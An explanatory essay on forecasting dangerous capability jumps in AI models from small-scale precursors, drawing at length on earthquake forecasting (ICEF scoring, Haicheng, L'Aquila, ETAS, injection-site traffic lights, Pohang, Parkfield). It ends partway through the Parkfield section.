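# Can small-scale precursors forecast dangerous capability jumps in larger AI models?

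## What a precursor is and how a forecast is scored

Companies that build large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually train each new model with more computing power than the last. Before a new model is finished, their researchers want to predict what it will be able to do, especially whether it will be able to do something dangerous, such as finding software flaws for an attacker or helping someone make a biological weapon. They can base these predictions on older and smaller models, perhaps some experimental ones, and, once training is under way, copies of the new model saved partway through.

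Delaying a training run as a precaution is expensive. Anthropic, which makes Claude, put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to the following January, as its chief executive Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how far the model behaves as its makers intend, and was not responding to an incident. A trustworthy forecast of the next model's abilities would help a company judge which runs to delay. Without one, it will sometimes delay harmless runs or go ahead with harmful ones.

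Seismologists have worked on a similar problem for much longer. They have looked for signs of coming earthquakes in small tremors, radon gas, groundwater, rock strain and animal behaviour, mostly with disappointing results. But they also worked out how to score a warning, and their methods apply to AI with few changes. *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (2011), by the International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting (ICEF), explains these methods clearly. The Italian government appointed the commission after the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake.

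### Predictions, forecasts and precursors

In ICEF's terms, a *prediction* is a yes-or-no statement that an earthquake within a stated range of magnitudes will or won't strike a stated area within a stated time. A prediction that an earthquake will strike is an alarm. It is a *false alarm* if no such earthquake comes, and an earthquake that strikes without an alarm is a *miss*. A *forecast* instead gives a probability between zero and one. AI researchers use these words more loosely and call any statement about a future model's score a prediction.

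Anyone with a forecast can turn it into yes-or-no predictions by choosing a threshold and raising an alarm whenever the probability exceeds it. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. The probability of a large earthquake over a short period is nearly always low, so, as ICEF points out, at least one of the two error rates will be high at any threshold. Using an alarm also loses information, since a 2% chance and a 40% chance may both trigger it.

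A *precursor* is an observable change that comes before an event and that people think is connected with it. A precursor is *diagnostic* only if it gives the place, time and size of the coming event with high probability and few errors. In the early 1990s an international panel of seismologists reviewed 40 proposed precursors. By 1994 it had rejected 31, left four undecided and put five on a preliminary list of significant ones. ICEF found in 2011 that nobody had yet shown any precursor to be diagnostic. *Foreshocks*, for example, are smaller earthquakes that precede larger ones nearby, but seismologists can't tell them from other small earthquakes until the larger ones have happened.

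A warning must also come early enough to be useful. The *lead time* is the interval between the warning and the event, which for an AI model may be measured by the amount of training instead of in days.

### What a warning sign is worth

How much we can learn from a sign depends on the *base rate*, which is how often the event happens when nobody has observed anything special. In a hypothetical example from ICEF, long-term records put the chance of an earthquake in a small area and short period at 0.01%, and a cluster of small tremors raises it to 1%. The *probability gain*, the new probability divided by the old, is 100. The tremors are very informative, but 99 times out of 100 no earthquake follows. The short-term models that ICEF reviewed gave similar figures, with nominal gains of 100 to 1,000 and a probability of a large, destructive earthquake that typically stayed below 1% per day.

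The same arithmetic applies to training runs. A *jump* is a rise in measured performance from near chance to competence over a small increase in scale or training. Take some invented figures. Say that 1% of runs produce a dangerous jump, and that a certain sign appears before 80% of jumps but also in 10% of the runs without one. The sign has just appeared. How likely is a jump? Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives

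$$P(\text{jump}\mid\text{sign})=\frac{0.80\times 0.01}{0.80\times 0.01+0.10\times 0.99}=\frac{0.008}{0.107}\approx 7.5\%.$$

Many people expect a much higher number. It is easier to see where 7.5% comes from by counting 10,000 runs:

| | Jump | No jump | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign appears | 80 | 990 | 1,070 |
| No sign | 20 | 8,910 | 8,930 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Harmless runs are so common that false alarms from a tenth of them far outnumber the 80 real warnings. Catching every jump would raise the share of warnings that are real to only about 9%. If the sign caught only as many jumps as it does now, but appeared in 1% of harmless runs instead of 10%, that share would be about 45%. So for rare events, most of the possible improvement comes from reducing false alarms.

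The table also shows that "false-alarm rate" can mean two different things. It can mean the share of harmless runs that set off the alarm, which is 10% here, or the share of alarms that are false, which is 990 in 1,070, or about 93%. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026), a study of warning signs inside training runs, uses the first sense. A reader who assumed the second would greatly overestimate how reliable the alarm is.

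The base rate of dangerous jumps is hard to estimate. Seismologists can estimate base rates from catalogues of past earthquakes, though for the largest ones the records are often too short. AI researchers have a short history and few events to work from, and the base rate may well differ between capabilities. If the base rate were 20% instead of 1%, the same sign would raise the chance of a jump to two in three.

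A 7.5% warning can still be useful. Under ICEF's rule, protective action is worth taking if the probability of the event is greater than the cost of the action divided by the loss it would prevent. At 7.5%, a delay is worthwhile if the harm it would prevent is more than about 13 times the cost of the delay. The hard part for both earthquakes and AI is estimating the harm.

### Why a list of successes proves nothing

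Radon is a radioactive gas that seeps out of rocks containing uranium, and laboratory experiments have found that fracturing rock releases more of it. One compilation that ICEF cites lists 125 changes in radon emission associated with 86 earthquakes, but only about 10% of all recorded radon anomalies came before an earthquake. The criteria for a success were also so generous that some earthquake would nearly always match. The anomalies in the literature came hours to months ahead, at distances of up to about 1,000 km, and before earthquakes of anything from magnitude 1.5 or less to 7.9.

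A list of successes gives only the 80 in the table, not the other three numbers. The list would look the same if the sign were unrelated to jumps and appeared in most runs.

In a *retrospective* test, the outcome is already known, so forecasters can easily adjust the definition of the sign, the waiting time or the threshold until the forecast fits the past, often without noticing. The usual remedy is a *prospective* test, in which the forecaster fixes the forecast before the outcome exists. The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability, an international project for testing earthquake forecasts, has strict rules to prevent such adjustments. Modellers hand over their model, the project settles the data source and scoring method in advance, and somebody else runs the tests.

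ICEF then judges a method by its reliability and its skill. *Reliability* is how closely the stated probabilities match what happens, so about one in ten of the occasions given a 10% chance should end in an earthquake. *Skill* is performance relative to some other method, often a plain forecast from the base rate. A forecast can be reliable and have no skill. ICEF's example is the prediction that an earthquake above magnitude 4 will strike somewhere in Italy during the next year, which is almost certain to come true and which anyone could make from the historical catalogue. A method can also have skill and still be of little use. Over two decades of prospective tests, a group of methods that search earthquake catalogues for patterns did better than the base rate by a statistically significant margin. But the probability gains were only between two and four, critics disputed the base rate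 used for comparison, and 30 to 70% of the alarms were false.

### From loss to abilities

The quantity AI researchers forecast best is the *loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text and which training directly reduces. In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, a model processes an enormous amount of text. At each point it outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers, its *parameters*, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the right token, so a model that always gave the right token a one in ten chance would have a loss of about 2.3.

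A *scaling law* is a fitted formula that relates loss, or another score, to the size of the model, the amount of data or the computing power. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and found that, with enough data, the loss followed a power law:

$$L(N)=\left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{\alpha_N},\qquad \alpha_N\approx 0.076.$$

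Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $N_c$ is a constant fitted to the data. Doubling $N$ multiplies the loss by about 0.95, and a tenfold increase multiplies it by about 0.84. The points fall on a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, so researchers can train a few small models and extend the line to estimate the loss of a large one.

A later version, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), takes model size and data together:

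$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

$D$ is the number of training tokens, and $E$ is a floor that the loss approaches as the model and the dataset grow. The other two terms are the extra loss from having too small a model and too little data. However, *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that this formula's errors grew as the gap in computing power widened between the runs used to fit it and the runs being predicted.

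A company worried about cyberattacks cares less about a model's loss than about whether the model can do a particular thing, and abilities need not follow the loss's smooth curve. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Word in Context, a test of word meaning, is one of the cases it lists. The largest version of GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance on this test when shown a single example. GPT-3's developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be to blame. Later PaLM, a Google model of broadly the same kind with 540 billion parameters, scored above chance without any major change of design, so the developers had drawn the wrong lesson from the failure of a model they knew very well.

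Researchers disagree about whether such jumps are real or result from how they score the tests. A *sharp metric* gives credit only for a fully correct answer, while a *smooth metric* also gives credit for partial progress. The same models can seem to jump on a sharp metric but improve steadily on a smooth one. The practical worry with a *dangerous capability*, meaning an ability that could cause severe harm, is having little time to prepare. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of models that suddenly become able to find and exploit critical software flaws at a certain scale, which would be harder to handle than a gradual improvement.

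A model's capabilities also depend on *post-training*, everything developers do to it after pretraining, such as fine-tuning it on chosen examples or using reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use. A scaling law fitted to pretraining loss does not account for either. Test results also depend on *elicitation*, the effort testers make to get a model to show the best it can do. Asking a model to work step by step can greatly improve its mathematics, as CSET notes, so a careless test may miss an ability that is already there.

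### Across sizes, and forward in time

Researchers can use small models to forecast the capabilities of a larger model that nobody has trained yet, or use early results from a training run to forecast later ones. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) recommended testing earlier and experimental models before a run begins, then testing the new model at regular intervals during it. Worrying results would be grounds for delaying or pausing the run.

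Forecasting from smaller models gives more warning, because the company can still decide not to start training the large one, but it assumes that the large model will keep behaving like the small ones. Forecasting from earlier in the same training run relies less on that assumption, because the design and usually the data stay the same. By then, however, the company has already spent part of the money, and the model may be close to gaining the ability being forecast.

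Forecasts of this second kind depend on *checkpoints*, which are copies of a model saved during training. Pythia, a family of openly available models that researchers often use for such work, has checkpoints at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, then at every 1,000th step up to 143,000. If a sign and the ability it is supposed to predict both appear between two checkpoints, researchers can't tell from the checkpoints which came first.

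Training results also depend partly on chance, because every run begins from random numbers set by a *seed*. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that models of the same size either solved a task reliably or failed it altogether, depending on the seed, and that larger models were more likely to succeed. A laboratory that trained one model per size might therefore see a clean jump in performance when only the probability of success had risen. If it also trains its largest model only once, a yes-or-no prediction from the small models will sometimes be wrong, even if the researchers measured every small model perfectly.

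## Small earthquakes as warnings: Haicheng, L'Aquila and fluid-injection sites

Small earthquakes have given seismologists more useful information about coming large ones than radon, groundwater or animal behaviour have. They are also the closest parallel in seismology to testing a small AI model to learn about a large one, because small and large earthquakes are the same kind of event at different sizes.

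### Haicheng and Tangshan

At 7:36 p.m. on 4 February 1975, a magnitude 7.0 earthquake struck near Haicheng, in Liaoning province in northeastern China. It destroyed or seriously damaged about 90% of the city's structures. Many residents had already gone outdoors, and the death toll was 2,041, far lower than the damage would suggest. The earthquake itself killed 1,328 of them. Another 372 froze and 341 died in fires, mostly in the days afterwards, as survivors camped in homemade tents in midwinter. One estimate is that without the evacuation, more than 150,000 people might have been killed or injured.

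After several large earthquakes hit northern China between 1966 and 1969, apparently moving northeast, Chinese scientists at a national meeting in 1970 chose Liaoning for closer study. At a second meeting in 1974, they concluded that an earthquake of magnitude 5 to 6 would strike around the northern Bohai Gulf within two years. That December, a series of tremors near Liaoyang, the largest of magnitude 4.8, led the provincial government to issue alerts, but no large earthquake came in the following weeks. The scientists then revised their forecast to magnitude 5.5 to 6 in the first half of 1975.

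The foreshocks began on 1 February and became intense about 25 hours before the main earthquake. Some exceeded magnitude 4, and people felt them across the province. People also reported odd animal behaviour and changes in wells.

For a long time, foreign scientists had few records they could use to check how the evacuation came about. *Predicting the 1975 Haicheng Earthquake*, by Kelin Wang, Qi-Fu Chen and colleagues (2006), reconstructs the events from declassified documents and interviews with witnesses. They found two official medium-term predictions but no official short-term one. On the day of the earthquake, one county government, Yingkou's, ordered people out of their homes at the urging of Cao Xianqing, who ran the county's earthquake office. Provincial scientists and officials also told local governments to take precautions, which Wang and colleagues consider in effect a prediction.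 But evacuation was very uneven, and local officials made many of the important decisions. The style of the local houses and the hour, when most people were still awake, also helped keep the death toll low.

Wang and colleagues concluded that the foreshocks were the most important precursor, although the other anomalies played a part. But Cao later said he had relied partly on an old saying that heavy autumn rain brings a winter earthquake.

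The warning at Haicheng came before the earthquake and was a real success for public safety, but it is much weaker evidence for a forecasting method. Nobody had decided in advance what pattern of tremors would justify an alarm, and the December alerts show that similar tremors could occur without a large earthquake following. The scientists also underestimated the earthquake's size. Each whole step in magnitude means about 32 times as much energy, so the earthquake released at least 30 times as much as the largest one they had forecast.

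Less than 18 months after the Haicheng earthquake, at 3:42 a.m. on 28 July 1976, another earthquake destroyed Tangshan, an industrial city about 400 km to the southwest. There was no foreshock sequence like Haicheng's, and officials gave the city no warning. The official death toll was about 242,000.

Estimates of how often earthquakes strike without unusual activity beforehand, as at Tangshan, depend heavily on how researchers count. Daniel Trugman and Zachary Ross (2019) searched a very detailed catalogue of southern Californian earthquakes and found unusual activity before 72% of 46 mainshocks of magnitude 4 or more. Martijn van den Ende and Jean-Paul Ampuero (2020) reanalysed the same mainshocks with a different statistical test and got 33%. Small earthquakes come in bursts anyway, so some bursts will precede a larger earthquake by chance, and the two teams allowed for this differently.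 Both figures show how many mainshocks had no unusual activity before them, but not how often unusual activity is a false alarm. Ross said in the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists finally know how big earthquakes start* (2019) that anomalous activity dies down on its own most of the time.

### L'Aquila

In January 2009 small earthquakes became more frequent around L'Aquila, the capital of Italy's Abruzzo region. Residents felt many of them, and schools evacuated several times. Giampaolo Giuliani, a technician at a nearby physics laboratory, made several predictions that the media attributed to his radon measurements. At least two, on 17 February and 30 March, were false alarms. The second reportedly concerned Sulmona, a town about 50 km away. The International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting (ICEF), which interviewed Giuliani, found no evidence that he gave the authorities a valid prediction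 of the main earthquake that followed.

The predictions alarmed the public, and officials tried to calm people down. Representatives of the civil protection department and the national geophysics institute, INGV, said that nobody had a validated method of predicting earthquakes, that swarms like this were common in the area, and that the probability of a much larger earthquake remained small. On 30 March, a magnitude 4.1 tremor struck, the largest so far. The government's expert commission on major risks met the next day and concluded that a sequence of small earthquakes was not a sure precursor of a strong one.

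Two more tremors, of magnitudes 3.9 and 3.5, shook the town late on 5 April and early on 6 April. A magnitude 6.3 earthquake followed at 3:32 a.m. It killed more than 300 people, injured at least 1,500 and displaced more than 65,000.

The three official points were defensible, but they left out that a small probability can still be a hundred times larger than usual. People deciding whether to sleep in an old stone house might have wanted to know that. Bernardo De Bernardinis, then deputy head of the civil protection department, went much further in a television interview just before the experts met, saying scientists had told him there was no danger, because the tremors were discharging energy.

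Small earthquakes do not release enough energy to prevent a large one. ICEF gives a ratio of about 10,000 magnitude 2 earthquakes for every magnitude 6 earthquake, but the magnitude 6 releases about a million times as much energy as a magnitude 2. Together, the 10,000 small earthquakes would therefore release only about 1% of the energy of the large one.

Prosecutors charged De Bernardinis and six scientists and engineers with manslaughter, arguing that they had assessed the risk carelessly and given false reassurance. Relatives testified that some victims had stayed indoors because of that reassurance. News reports abroad often misdescribed the case as a trial for failing to predict an earthquake. In October 2012 the court convicted all seven and sentenced each to six years in prison. An appeals court acquitted the six experts in November 2014 and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years,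 and Italy's highest court upheld both decisions a year later.

ICEF finished its report before the trial. Its account of the official statements has a limitation because two of the later defendants, Franco Barberi and Enzo Boschi, had advised the commission, and a third, Mauro Dolce, had helped give it its mandate. The report's statistical conclusions don't depend on these three men's version of events.

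### The ETAS model

Suppose officials had asked for a number on 31 March. Seismologists would probably have used an *epidemic-type aftershock sequence* (ETAS) model, which treats earthquakes a little like infections. Some happen spontaneously. Each one can trigger others, and those can trigger more. The model combines three regularities that seismologists have found in earthquake catalogues:

- An earthquake triggers exponentially more aftershocks the larger its magnitude.
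- The rate of aftershocks falls roughly in inverse proportion to the time since the earthquake.
- Large earthquakes are rarer than small ones by a fixed ratio, usually about ten to one for each step in magnitude. This is the Gutenberg-Richter relation.

A simple version, leaving out location, gives the expected rate of earthquakes at time $t$ as

$$\lambda(t)=\mu+\sum_{t_i<t}\frac{K\,10^{\alpha(M_i-M_c)}}{(t-t_i+c)^{p}}.$$

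Here $\mu$ is the rate of spontaneous earthquakes. The sum adds a contribution from each past earthquake $i$, which struck at time $t_i$ with magnitude $M_i$. $M_c$ is the smallest magnitude included in the model, and researchers fit the constants $K$, $\alpha$, $c$ and $p$ to an earthquake catalogue. Larger and more recent earthquakes raise the rate more.

The equation gives the expected number of earthquakes, and the model draws each one's magnitude at random from the Gutenberg-Richter relation, whatever triggered it. A magnitude 3 tremor usually triggers smaller ones, and very occasionally it triggers a 6. We then call the magnitude 3 tremor a foreshock, though there was nothing special about it beforehand. ETAS models with no separate category for foreshocks still reproduce many short-term patterns in real catalogues, including some features of foreshock sequences.

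This explains why the probability of a large earthquake stays low even during a swarm. With the usual ten-to-one ratio, about one in 10,000 earthquakes of magnitude 2 or more reaches magnitude 6. The chance of a magnitude 6 tomorrow is therefore about the expected number of earthquakes of magnitude 2 or more, divided by 10,000. The rates below are invented:

| Expected earthquakes of magnitude 2 or more per day | Gain over a quiet day | Chance of magnitude 6 or more that day |
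|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (a quiet period) | 1 | 0.001% |
| 10 | 100 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1% |

A rough estimate for L'Aquila is also low. In southern California, about 6% of earthquakes are foreshocks of a larger one within five days. If the same held in Abruzzo, the magnitude 4.1 tremor of 30 March had about a 6% chance of leading to a larger earthquake. The chance of one at least two magnitudes larger was a hundredth of that, 0.06%, or about 1 in 1,700. Under ICEF's cost rule, evacuating the town for those five days would have been worthwhile only if the loss prevented was at least 1,700 times the cost of leaving.

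The same method works much better after a large earthquake, because the expected rates of further earthquakes are then so high. On the morning after the L'Aquila earthquake, INGV began issuing 24-hour aftershock forecasts as a scientific test. Later statistical tests showed that these forecasts reliably tracked the sequence in space and time, with significant skill. Six aftershocks reached magnitude 5 or more, and two of them caused further damage within three days.

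Some seismologists think ETAS leaves out the slow slip that may begin on a fault before it breaks. If slow slip sets off the foreshocks, they might differ from ordinary tremors in a way that instruments could detect. A case from west Texas favours ordinary triggering, in which one earthquake sets off another, though one sequence can't settle the general question. Eleven foreshocks came about six and a half hours before a magnitude 4.8 earthquake near Mentone in 2020. *Foreshocks, aftershocks, and static stress triggering of the 2020 Mw 4.8 Mentone Earthquake* reports that nine of the eleven began where the first and largest (magnitude 4.0) had increased the stress, and that this first foreshock could also have triggered the mainshock.

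### Testing forecasts in advance

The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability, which runs prospective tests of models like ETAS, began work in 2007. It grew out of an earlier contest in California, in which research teams submitted forecasts for the next five years.

In a typical test the organisers divide a region into a grid of small cells, and each model must state in advance how many earthquakes of each size to expect in each cell. After the test period they count what happened. If the model expected $\lambda_j$ earthquakes in cell $j$ and $n_j$ occurred, one standard score is

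$$L=\sum_j\left(n_j\ln\lambda_j-\lambda_j-\ln n_j!\right).$$

The first term raises a model's score for forecasting many earthquakes where earthquakes struck. The second subtracts the total number of earthquakes the model forecast, including those in cells where none occurred. A modeller therefore can't do well by raising the forecast everywhere, which is the trick behind many lists of successful predictions. The last term is the same for every model. To compare two models, the testers divide the difference between the models' scores by the number of earthquakes, which gives the average advantage per earthquake on a logarithmic scale.

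The Californian contest ran from 2006 to 2010, and 31 earthquakes of about magnitude 5 or more struck the test region. The most successful forecast came from Agnès Helmstetter, Yan Kagan and David Jackson, who had mapped where past earthquakes as small as magnitude 2 had occurred and smoothed the result. The test left no room for hindsight, so this is good evidence that small earthquakes help to forecast larger ones, though mainly where they will occur. The method gave the same rate for every day of the five years, and it took the proportion of large earthquakes from the general relation instead of estimating it from the small ones.

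ICEF recommended that any model in official use be continuously tested in this way against long-term forecasts and rival short-term models. In 2011, none of the six countries it surveyed had a regularly updated national forecasting system. INGV has since built one for Italy, which produces weekly probabilities for the civil protection authorities.

### Why buildings matter more

The L'Aquila earthquake was no surprise in the long-term view. The town lies in a zone about 30 km wide along the central Apennines that Italy's 2004 hazard map had marked as one of the most dangerous in the country. Geologists had identified the fault that broke as active, but they had mapped it only roughly, and it was missing from the national database of earthquake sources.

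Maps like this one show the strength of shaking that has a 10% chance of being exceeded at each place within 50 years, and engineers use them to set building standards. Spread evenly, 10% in 50 years is about 1 in 170,000 per day. If a swarm raised that chance a thousandfold, it would still be about 0.6% per day. An official with a short-term forecast must decide whether to disrupt a whole town over a risk of that size, and may have to decide again every day for months, as at L'Aquila. A strong building protects the people inside throughout that time, and also when an earthquake comes without foreshocks.

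In August 2016, an earthquake of about magnitude 6 struck central Italy between the towns of Amatrice and Norcia, without a noticeable foreshock sequence. Nearly 300 people died, most of them in and around Amatrice. Nobody died in Norcia, where many owners had strengthened their buildings after earthquakes in 1979 and 1997. The shaking differed between the two towns, so building quality probably explains only part of the difference in deaths. Five years earlier, ICEF had judged long-term models to be the most important forecasting tools for civil protection, because they guide building codes and the strengthening of older buildings. It thought nobody had convincingly demonstrated the benefits of short-term forecasts.

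### Traffic lights at injection sites

Some earthquakes, unlike natural ones, have a human cause that people can stop. Companies pump fluid underground to crack rock for oil and gas (fracking), dispose of wastewater, extract heat or store carbon dioxide. The fluid can raise the pressure inside a fault and weaken the grip between its two sides, so that it slips. Verdon and colleagues (2023) list damaging earthquakes of this kind, with magnitudes of 5.5 to 5.8, in Oklahoma, South Korea and China.

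The usual safeguard is a *traffic-light* rule. While the light is green, the operator injects as planned. If a tremor exceeds a first threshold, the light turns yellow and the operator takes precautions such as pumping more slowly. If a tremor exceeds a second threshold, the light turns red and the operator stops injecting. AI companies have adopted similar rules that use test results instead of magnitudes.

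Regulators often write these rules after a scare. In January 2015, a magnitude 4.4 earthquake near a fracking site shook Fox Creek in Alberta, Canada. Less than a month later, the provincial regulator ordered companies in the area to assess the hazard, monitor tremors and follow a traffic-light protocol (Shipman, MacDonald and Byrnes, 2018). In neighbouring British Columbia, the standard threshold for stopping work is magnitude 4.0, but the regulator lowered it to 3.0 in one sensitive area, the Kiskatinaw, according to Geoscience BC.

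Schultz and colleagues (2021) set the red-light magnitude by working back from the amount of nuisance and damage a community will accept. They applied the method to the Eagle Ford, a shale formation in Texas. Jack Baker, one of the researchers, told Stanford News (2020) when discussing this approach that the magnitude varies from place to place because soft soil amplifies shaking and some buildings can't withstand much of it.

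All such traffic-light rules assume that earthquake magnitudes build up gradually, so that a yellow-sized tremor comes before a red-sized one, and that they don't grow much after injection stops. In *Green, yellow, red, or out of the blue?*, Verdon and Bommer (2020) checked both assumptions against fracking records from several countries. In most cases, the largest jump from the earlier tremors to a bigger one was less than two magnitude units. In a quarter of cases, the largest earthquake came after injection had ended, and it exceeded the earlier ones by up to 1.6 units. Verdon and Bommer concluded that regulators may need to set the red light as much as two units below the earthquake they want to avoid.

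With that margin, most shutdowns will be false alarms. If earthquakes become ten times more common with each step down in magnitude, a company that stops at magnitude 3 to avoid a magnitude 5 will face about a hundred magnitude 3 tremors for every magnitude 5. A false alarm is at least much less disruptive than in a town, since the operator only has to turn off a pump.

Britain set a very low threshold for pausing injection. At Preston New Road, a fracking site in Lancashire, it was magnitude 0.5, too weak for anyone to feel. In August 2019, about three days after the last injection, a magnitude 2.9 earthquake struck there and slightly damaged some houses. The government suspended fracking in England that November.

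### Pohang

The worst failure happened at Pohang in South Korea, where engineers were injecting water into hot rock more than 4 km down to develop a geothermal plant. A magnitude 3.2 earthquake struck in April 2017 after one round of injection. The engineers stopped, then resumed in August with a gentler method designed to keep tremors below magnitude 2.0. The largest that month was 1.9, so the method had met its target. After a final round, they stopped pumping on 18 September. On 15 November, a magnitude 5.5 earthquake hit the city, injuring 135 people and causing tens of millions of dollars of damage.

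A red light could no longer help by then, because the pumps had been off for two months. The more serious mistake was resuming work after the April earthquake without a new estimate of how large the next one could be, even though that earthquake had shown that the injections had disturbed a fault big enough to produce a magnitude 3.2. Some engineers believed that the volume of injected water limits the size of the earthquake it can cause. A widely used formula based on this idea gives a maximum below magnitude 4 for the roughly 12,800 cubic metres injected at Pohang. The formula fails if the water triggers a fault that natural forces have already strained close to breaking, because most of the energy then comes from the fault.

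A project near Helsinki had a very different result in 2018. Its engineers injected even more water, about 18,000 cubic metres, about 6 km down. They adjusted the pumping as tremors came in and had agreed to stop at magnitude 2.1. The largest earthquake was 1.9. The traffic light may not explain the difference, since the largest tremor at Pohang in August 2017 was also 1.9. The rock at Helsinki may have had no large fault ready to slip.

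According to Sciworthy, a 2025 study by Yinlin Ji and colleagues found that engineers at Pohang might have been able to prevent the earthquakes by pumping fluid back out of the ground after they stopped injecting it. The study was retrospective, so the method still needs a trial at a working site.

### What the newest studies add

*Tiny tremors can't always warn when fracking will trigger a bigger quake* (Gramling, August 2026) reports on a study of 70,000 earthquakes. Tiny tremors often preceded the larger earthquakes linked to fracking, which would have given operators a reason to stop injecting. But even in this sample, which is far larger than the famous sequences on which much of the debate has relied, some of the larger earthquakes came without such a warning.

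Warning tremors sometimes go undetected. Researchers re-examining seismic records from Arkansas found more than 14,000 small earthquakes that earlier catalogues had missed, and traced most of them to fracking at 17 of 53 wells, according to Stanford News (2017). Small tremors can also reveal hidden faults. In a similar study of Oklahoma and Kansas, 60 faults had produced earthquakes above magnitude 4 within a decade, and nearly all of these faults were previously unmapped. PreventionWeb reports that earlier tiny earthquakes would have been enough to trace 48 of the 60. Tracing faults this way helps in deciding where not to inject fluid, since a longer fault can produce a larger earthquake. This method can't show when an earthquake will happen, and the researchers already knew which faults to examine.

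Timing and distance also make small earthquakes harder to use as warnings. Canada's largest induced earthquake, of magnitude 5.6, struck northern Alberta in November 2022. *Detailed Seismological Observations from the ML 5.6 Reno Earthquake Sequence* (Verdon, Boeckx and colleagues, 2026) connects it with wastewater disposal and traces the activity back to 2017. Five years is plenty of notice, but an operator can't use a sign that lasts that long to predict the month of a large earthquake. *A Major Carbon Storage Project Has Been Linked to Magnitude-4 Earthquakes* (Starr, 2026) describes earthquakes 35 km from the Quest carbon storage site in central Alberta. A traffic-light system that counts only tremors close to the well would miss those.

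Researchers are trying to replace fixed thresholds with adaptive ones, which use the tremors recorded so far to forecast the largest magnitude still to come. The Clean Air Task Force's *Induced Seismicity Fact Sheet* (2026) supports the idea for geothermal projects but says the forecasts need to become more accurate.

One method tests whether something limits the size of a site's tremors by measuring how much each record-breaking tremor exceeds the previous record. If nothing limits the magnitudes, the Gutenberg-Richter relation implies that these jumps have the same statistical distribution as the amounts by which tremors exceed the smallest magnitude counted. If something does limit them, such as the size of the cracks the fluid is opening, the jumps shrink as the record approaches the limit. Schultz (2026), in *The Bound Growth of Induced Earthquakes Could De-risk Hydraulic Fracturing*,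 applied such tests to four wells. The tremors at Helsinki and at the first Preston New Road well appeared to have a limit. At the second Preston New Road well, where the magnitude 2.9 tremor occurred, and at a geothermal test site in Utah, the tremors were limited at first but ceased to be as the injection moved on to a fault. Schultz could clearly pick out the stages of injection that led to the shutdown at Preston New Road. However, the data from all four wells were already complete, whereas an operator would have to recognise the change from a handful of record-breaking tremors during injection.

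## Parkfield: a prediction made in advance and a fault full of instruments

After the evacuation of Haicheng, many seismologists believed they would soon predict earthquakes routinely. In September 1975, *Time* magazine ran a cover story claiming that the United States, China and the Soviet Union were already doing so, and the US National Research Council urged Congress to fund a long-term programme, according to Literary Hub's *So, Can We Actually Predict Earthquakes?*. Seismologists also had a theory of why precursors should exist, and in the 1980s American researchers set up an experiment at Parkfield, California, to look for them.

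### The dilatancy-diffusion theory

Earthquakes send two main kinds of wave through rock. P waves squeeze and stretch it, while S waves shake it from side to side and travel more slowly. In the 1970s, researchers in California and the Soviet Union reported that the ratio of the two speeds had changed by about 10% before some earthquakes. The *dilatancy-diffusion* theory explained how this could happen:

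1. As stress builds up around a fault, tiny cracks open and the rock swells, which is called dilatancy.
2. Groundwater doesn't fill the new cracks at once. Rock with partly empty cracks is easier to squeeze, so P waves slow down more than S waves and the ratio falls.
3. The drop in water pressure makes the two sides of the fault grip each other harder, which delays the earthquake.
4. Water seeps in from the surrounding rock (diffusion). The ratio recovers, the pressure rises, the grip weakens and the fault slips.

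The cracking and the moving water could also explain reports of changes in radon, well levels and the rock's electrical conductivity. Because water would take longer to refill a larger cracked region, the duration of the anomaly should indicate the size of the coming earthquake. If the theory was right, seismologists had a precursor that indicated an earthquake's place, time and size.

Better measurements did not confirm the supposed fall and recovery in the ratio. ICEF reports that later measurements showed changes of less than 1 or 2%, which researchers had trouble reproducing. Improved models of cracking and fluid flow didn't produce the pattern either. One likely reason for the early results is that researchers often timed waves from natural earthquakes, so an error in an earthquake's location could look like a change in the rock.

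### Six earthquakes and a deadline

Parkfield is a tiny town on the San Andreas fault, about halfway between San Francisco and Los Angeles. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck there in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966. The last three looked almost identical on seismographs in the Netherlands, and in both 1934 and 1966 a magnitude 5.1 foreshock came 17 minutes before the main earthquake. Seismologists call an earthquake that keeps recurring on the same section of a fault a *characteristic earthquake*. It was plausible that Parkfield's would recur regularly, because the fault to the northwest creeps steadily and so adds stress to the Parkfield section at a nearly constant rate.

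In *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment*, Bakun and Lindh (1985) predicted with 95% confidence that the next Parkfield earthquake would come before 1993. The US Geological Survey announced in April 1985 that state and federal panels had reviewed and accepted the forecast (USGS, 1985). According to *Earthquake prediction lessons from Parkfield Experiment*, this was the first earthquake prediction that the federal panel had approved.

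The intervals between the six earthquakes were 24, 20, 21, 12 and 32 years. Their mean is 21.8 years and their standard deviation, a measure of how much they vary, is

$$s=\sqrt{\frac{2.2^2+1.8^2+0.8^2+9.8^2+10.2^2}{4}}\approx 7.2\text{ years}.$$

Adding the mean to 1966 gives 1988. If the intervals follow a normal distribution, the 95% range for the next one is

$$21.8\pm 2.78\times 7.2\times\sqrt{1+\tfrac{1}{5}}\approx 21.8\pm 22\text{ years}.$$

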